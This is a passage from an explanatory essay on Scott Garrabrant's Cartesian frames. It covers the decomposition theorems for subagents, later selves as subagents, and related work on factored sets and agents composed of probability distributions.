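Equal images don't guarantee a multiplicative subagent, as the dessert example shows. Alice's promise not to let Bob decide leaves both desserts possible, so the image stays the same. But merging identical columns leaves the committed Alice's frame with only one column. Any morphism from it to her old frame must therefore send each option to a row whose entries are all the same, so none reaches "let Bob decide". The promise makes her an additive subagent of her earlier self, but not a multiplicative one.

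The proof that the two conditions imply the externalizing definition extends the earlier proof for currying. Let X be C's options, Y be the set of all morphisms from C to D, and Z be D's environment options, with g(a) ⋆ f as the outcome. As before, grouping Y with Z gives copies of C's columns, and the first condition ensures that no column is missing. Grouping X with Y instead gives copies of D's rows, and the second condition ensures that no row is missing.

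This version is also symmetric, since replacing C and D by D* and C* exchanges the two conditions, so C ◃× D exactly when D* ◃× C*. In the externalizing definition, this amounts to swapping X and Z while Y stays in the middle. Moving Bob from the pair into Alice's environment makes the agent smaller and the environment larger, which from the environment's side is like gaining a teammate. Commitments have no such symmetry, because the environment does not gain an option when the agent gives up a row.

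### Every subagent relation combines the two

Some subagents fit neither definition. Suppose the pair have one more joint option, which is to dismantle the machine before anyone sits down at the buttons. Call the resulting world 2. The frames are then:

| Frame | Matrix |
|---|---|
| D, the pair with all their options | the column 0, 1, 2 |
| M, the pair after agreeing to leave the machine alone | the column 0, 1 |
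| C, Alice at her button | the rows (0 0) and (0 1) |

Alice is a subagent of D because each of her columns is a way of choosing among D's worlds. She is not a multiplicative subagent of D, since world 2 is missing from her matrix. Nor is she an additive one, since deleting rows from a single column cannot produce two different columns. But M is an additive subagent of D, and Alice is a multiplicative subagent of M.

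The *first decomposition theorem* establishes that this always works: C ◃ D if and only if some frame M satisfies

C ◃× M ◃+ D.

C ◃ D holds exactly when C ◃× M ◃+ D for some frame M. To prove this, first suppose C ◃ D. Then C ≃ D°(G) for some frame G whose entries are options of D. Let M be D with only the rows that appear in G. Then M ◃+ D by the committing definition. Every option of M appears in G, and D°(G) is the same frame as M°(G) because both use the same rows, so C ◃× M by the currying definition. Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive, so C ◃× M ◃+ D gives C ◃ D.

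In a comment under *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant described ◃ as the transitive closure of ◃+ and ◃×, so a chain of additive and multiplicative steps connects any subagent to its superagent. The theorem is stronger because it limits the chain to two steps in a fixed order.

Garrabrant illustrates the difference with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the original group, and Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Alice the baseball player would need a different frame, because she would have different options and a different environment.

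He adds that the split may be less natural in other cases, and some of the odd subagents from the previous section are examples. A stranger who has no button and only finds out whether the Earth survives has the single-row frame (0 1). This makes the stranger a multiplicative subagent of the original pair, a "team member" whose teammates decide everything. The frame ⊤, which has one option and no columns, is even odder. It is a subagent of Alice at her button, but the M that the proof constructs is Alice after she has ruled out all her options.

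The split need not be unique either. If Alice could also have dismantled the machine by herself, her frame in the machine example would have a third row, (2 2). This more capable Alice is a multiplicative subagent of D, and giving up the third row turns her into the original Alice, so here the team comes first and the commitment second. The theorem guarantees that we can describe any subagent as a member of a committed team, but C and D don't determine whether anybody made the commitment, or who did.

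A *second decomposition theorem* does the same for single morphisms. A morphism from C to D exists exactly when some frame M is equivalent both to C with some columns deleted and to D with some rows deleted. Garrabrant writes this as C ◃*+ M ◃+ D. M pairs C's agent with D's environment, and its entry for a and f is the world given by both sides of the morphism equation.

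## What can the definition be used for, and where does it fall short?

The definition's most developed use is describing one agent at different times. In the last post of his sequence, Garrabrant treats an agent's later self as a subagent of its earlier self. He proves that the later self controls no more of the world than the earlier self did and observes at least as much of it.

### Later selves as subagents

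In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees that and picks the third. The eight possible numbers are the worlds. A frame doesn't represent time, so each option must be a complete plan. Yosef's plan consists of a first digit and one of four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit, or reverse it. He therefore has eight plans, which are the rows of the frame. Zoe has four rules of the same kind for responding to Yosef's first digit, and these are the columns.

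Garrabrant defines observing in terms of options too. An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has an option that leads to the same world as a whenever the fact holds and to the same world as b whenever it doesn't. By this test, Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit. If a starts with 0 and b starts with 1, combining them would require him to know what Zoe was going to pick before he picked his own first digit. But he can use her digit when he chooses the third.

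To capture this, Garrabrant externalizes the first digit, moving that choice into the environment. Take a frame (A, E, ·) and some way of sorting the worlds into groups, here by first digit. Two of the agent's options belong together if, whatever the environment does, they lead to worlds in the same group. Let B be the resulting collection of sets of options. An option in the new frame is a function q that picks one option q(b) from each set b in B. An environment option is a pair (b, e), and the rule is

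q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

The environment now picks b, and the agent has a plan ready for each b it might pick.

Yosef's eight options fall into two sets of four, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pick one from each. The environment has 2 × 4 = 8 options, but only their first two digits matter, so merging duplicates leaves four columns. The 16 rows are all the possible rules for choosing the third digit given the first two. Yosef can now observe Zoe's digit, because he can follow one rule if she picks 0 and another if she picks 1.

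Yosef gains rows when he loses the choice of the first digit because he now needs a plan for both possible values. Before, if he picked 0 himself, it made no difference what he would have done after a 1.

Repeating this for each moment in the game gives a chain of frames:

| Moment | Yosef's frame (rows × columns) | What he still decides |
|---|---|---|
| before the first digit | 8 × 4 | first and third digits |
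| after the first digit | 16 × 4 | third digit |
| after Zoe's digit | 16 × 4 | third digit |
| after the third digit | 1 × 8 | nothing |

Each frame is a multiplicative subagent of the one above it. Nothing changes when Zoe moves, because Yosef gives up no choice at that point and his plans already allow for both of her digits. At the end he has only one option, so he controls nothing. He observes everything, but only trivially, because he never has two different options to combine.

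Control cannot grow over time because the earlier self can adopt the later self's plan. If Yosef's later self can guarantee that the number ends in 0, his earlier self can guarantee it too, by adopting the same plan and adding any first digit. In general, a team can ensure whatever one of its members can ensure, as long as the others have at least one option each. Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control over the world and gains the ability to condition on it.

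Yosef's later self could also be an additive subagent. Once he has picked 0, we can delete the four rows that start with 1, as we would for a promise. Merging duplicates then leaves a 4 × 2 frame in which he can observe Zoe's digit as well. On this view, time eliminates possible worlds. On the view behind the chain, which Garrabrant considers better motivated, time only distinguishes them. The definition of a subagent is compatible with both views, so we can't use it to decide whether getting older is more like making a promise or leaving a decision to a teammate.

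Externalizing gives another test for observation when combined with its counterpart, *internalizing*, which moves a choice from the environment to the agent. Garrabrant proves that an agent can observe a fact exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it returns the original frame, up to equivalence. Suppose somebody decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain, which is a 2 × 2 frame. If we internalize the rain, she controls the weather too. If we then externalize it, she gets a 4 × 2 frame in which one of her options is to carry the umbrella only when it rains. This frame isn't equivalent to the original, so she couldn't observe the rain.

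### Proposals for other uses

Outside his treatment of time and observation, Garrabrant mostly suggests applications. He wrote that he would not be surprised if frames helped with subsystem alignment, and that they might help us reason about committees, subcommittees and their members, but he did not work out either application.

In an example from Rohin Shah's summary, Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. Externalizing the first decision leaves a subagent that must have both a recipe and a restaurant ready, because the planner, now part of the environment, may call for either. This clearly describes how a planner and an executor divide the work. But the example has no way to represent aims, and the trouble in subsystem alignment comes from an executor with aims of its own.

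Garrabrant and colleagues propose using the definition to study group rationality in philosophy. Some philosophers hold that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. One way to investigate this is to count a group as rational if all its members succeed, but then the group has no actions of its own. With frames, the group is an agent with options, so we can apply the same standard of rationality to it and to its members. The approach also differs from social choice theory, where the group and its members have preferences over the same alternatives, because a superagent's options can differ from those of its subagents.

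Garrabrant and colleagues also ask how sensitive a superagent's success is to misaligned subagents, and which subagents are most important to keep aligned. They leave both questions open, but the button example shows that we can use frames to answer part of the first. Alice and Bob can each destroy the Earth alone, so one misaligned member is enough. If we rewired the machine so that both had to press, neither could ensure destruction and either could prevent it. We can compare the two designs without knowing what anyone wants. But we can't use the frames to decide whether to worry more about Alice or Bob, because their frames are identical.

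### Missing preferences, worlds and agents

Preferences would be the easiest thing to add to a frame, since a function that assigns a number to each world turns the frame into a table of payoffs. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utility to be less difficult than probability. They list a probability measure over environments as future work, because without one we cannot state that an agent maximizes expected utility.

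Probabilities may be awkward to combine with subagents. For Alice, Bob's button is part of the environment, so she would assign a probability to his pressing it. For Alice and Bob together, the same act is a free choice. A theory that included both probabilities and subagents would have to explain how these two descriptions are related. Until we have one, we can use a frame to work out what damage a part could do to the whole, but not whether the part is working against it.

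A deeper problem is that the framework assumes a set of possible worlds from the start, which Garrabrant says does not fit well with *logical uncertainty*. For example, someone who hasn't worked out whether a large number is prime is uncertain between two answers, but only one is possible. Garrabrant calls connecting the framework with logical uncertainty a major open problem. It matters for embedded agency in particular, because an agent smaller than its world cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows.

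In a related puzzle, an agent reads a proof of what it is about to do and then has to choose. Its choice helps determine whether such a proof exists, so the proof isn't an ordinary input. Garrabrant wants to say that deciding how to respond to the proof comes "earlier" than the proof in some logical sense, and he hoped frames would be a step towards making this precise.

The framework also does not help us find agents. Shah warned readers not to expect a result about how to pick out the agents inside a neural network. Frames treat choice as fundamental, so they describe agency from the inside and do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

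He illustrated this with an intentionally unnatural frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral otherwise. The frame is valid, and by the same reasoning that makes Alice part of the pair, the atmosphere is a multiplicative subagent of the whole climate. We have to decide beforehand that something is an agent, and we can't use the definition to check whether we are right.

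Even when the agents are obvious, the frames can be enormous, because each row is a whole plan. If Yosef saw ten binary digits before picking one of his own, he would need a row for every rule that assigns a digit to each of the 1,024 sequences he might see, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ rows. Garrabrant also left open whether deciding if a morphism exists between two frames is NP-complete (among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check), though he did not think the question especially important.

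### From frames to factored sets

By 2021 Garrabrant had moved on to a different framework, *finite factored sets*, and he explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. A frame starts from a function that takes a pair (a, e) to a world, and he had come to think that this function should itself be derived. The definition assumes that each pair leads to exactly one world and that we can vary a and e independently of each other. Garrabrant wanted to know what that independence consists in.

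A factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with some *factors*. Each factor is a partition, which divides the possibilities into non-overlapping groups, and choosing one group from each factor must leave exactly one possibility. For example, the three digits are factors of the set of three-digit binary numbers. Whether the first two digits match also gives a partition, but we can derive it from the first two factors. Two partitions are *orthogonal* if they don't depend on any of the same factors, so the first digit is orthogonal to the second.

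The categorical definition of a subagent, that every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, translates quite naturally to factored sets if we think of ⊥ as the world. The partitions C, D and W represent the subagent's choices, the superagent's choices and whatever we care about in the world. C is a subagent of D if *D screens off C from W*, meaning that C is orthogonal to W given D. Garrabrant describes a team that affects the world only through its official output. Once we know the output, we learn nothing more about the world from one member's part in the internal discussion.

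In the button example, the factors are Alice's choice and Bob's. If we know what the pair does, we know whether the Earth survives, so the pair screens Alice off from the Earth's fate. Bob alone does not, because if he refrains, the Earth's fate depends on her. In Cartesian frames, however, Alice and Bob have the same matrix, so each counts as a subagent of the other. A factored set distinguishes Alice's choice from Bob's, which is an improvement if we want "subagent" to mean something like "part".

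The translation leaves some oddities. A stranger with no button still counts as a subagent of the pair, because once we know what the pair did, we learn nothing more about the Earth from the stranger's choices. The new relation is also symmetric between C and W. If D screens off Alice's choice from the Earth's fate, it also screens off the Earth's fate from Alice's choice, so we could swap the subagent and the world. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant agreed that it could, but saw no good reason to add a restriction, since he wanted to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. He conceded that the translation might lose something.

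Commitments are harder to express in the new framework, because a promise removes possibilities while a partition only divides them up. Garrabrant used a team as his example when he explained the translation. The original concept covered both teams and promises, so it may not carry over unchanged. Garrabrant also told Filan that he felt a little more confused about how to define an agent in the new framework than he had been before it.

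### Proof checkers and many-agent frames

One reader set about formalizing the Cartesian Frames sequence in higher-order logic (HOL), a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran into a problem of size. In HOL it is convenient for the objects of a category to form a set, but no set can contain a different frame for each of its own subsets, because a set always has more subsets than elements (Cantor's theorem). The reader asked whether finite frames would be enough, and Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, as he had mostly imagined finite cases. The restriction would, however, exclude his infinite example of two agents that are subagents of each other.

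Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, uses frames to model language models as simulators that can represent many characters at once. He replaces the matrix with an array that has one dimension for each agent, and he adds probabilities, so that an agent can bring something about with a given probability. None of these agents contains another, so Marks builds on Garrabrant's way of representing choices but not on his account of subagents.

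### Agents made of beliefs instead of options

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit lists three things he wants from a theory of agents composed of agents. The whole and its parts should be the same type of object. The theory should be able to describe real situations, such as a superagent that gains agency by reducing its members' agency. Its objects should represent intentionality, which includes beliefs and goals. Kulveit calls Cartesian frames a "nice stab roughly at this direction" but finds them better suited to actions than to beliefs or goals. They meet his first requirement, since a footballer and a team are both frames.

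Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both its beliefs and its preferences. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They chose this utility because language models train on the same quantity. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to a power that gives the agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products to add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

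Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a dessert. Alice gives cake 90%, pie 9% and fruit 1%, while Bob gives cake 90%, pie 1% and fruit 9%. With equal weights, the combination gives cake 93.75% and the others 3.125% each. Alice's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, and by symmetry so does Bob's. Each gives up some chance of their second choice, but cake, which they both favour, becomes more likely, and each person's least favourite stays rare.

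Lee and colleagues prove that when two agents with different distributions over only two outcomes combine, one can never gain without the other losing. For example, if Alice gives the Earth's survival 60% and Bob gives it 90%, the combination gives it about 79%, which is better for Alice and worse for Bob.

They also prove that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, as a person's desire for sleep might when she joins a productive team. This result bears directly on subsystem alignment. Garrabrant's relation is transitive, so a part of a part is always a part, but what benefits an agent doesn't always benefit its parts. Frames cannot express this result because they contain no notion of benefit.

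However, the agents in Lee and colleagues' model have no options to choose from. The model has no row that Alice could pick to destroy the Earth whatever Bob does, so it cannot represent the danger that the button example illustrates. It also equates what an agent expects with what it wants, although a person can expect a disaster and dread it.

Lee and colleagues' account doesn't locate agents inside a neural network either. They prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of different members, so the existence of a split isn't evidence that a network contains agents. They add that the members in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.
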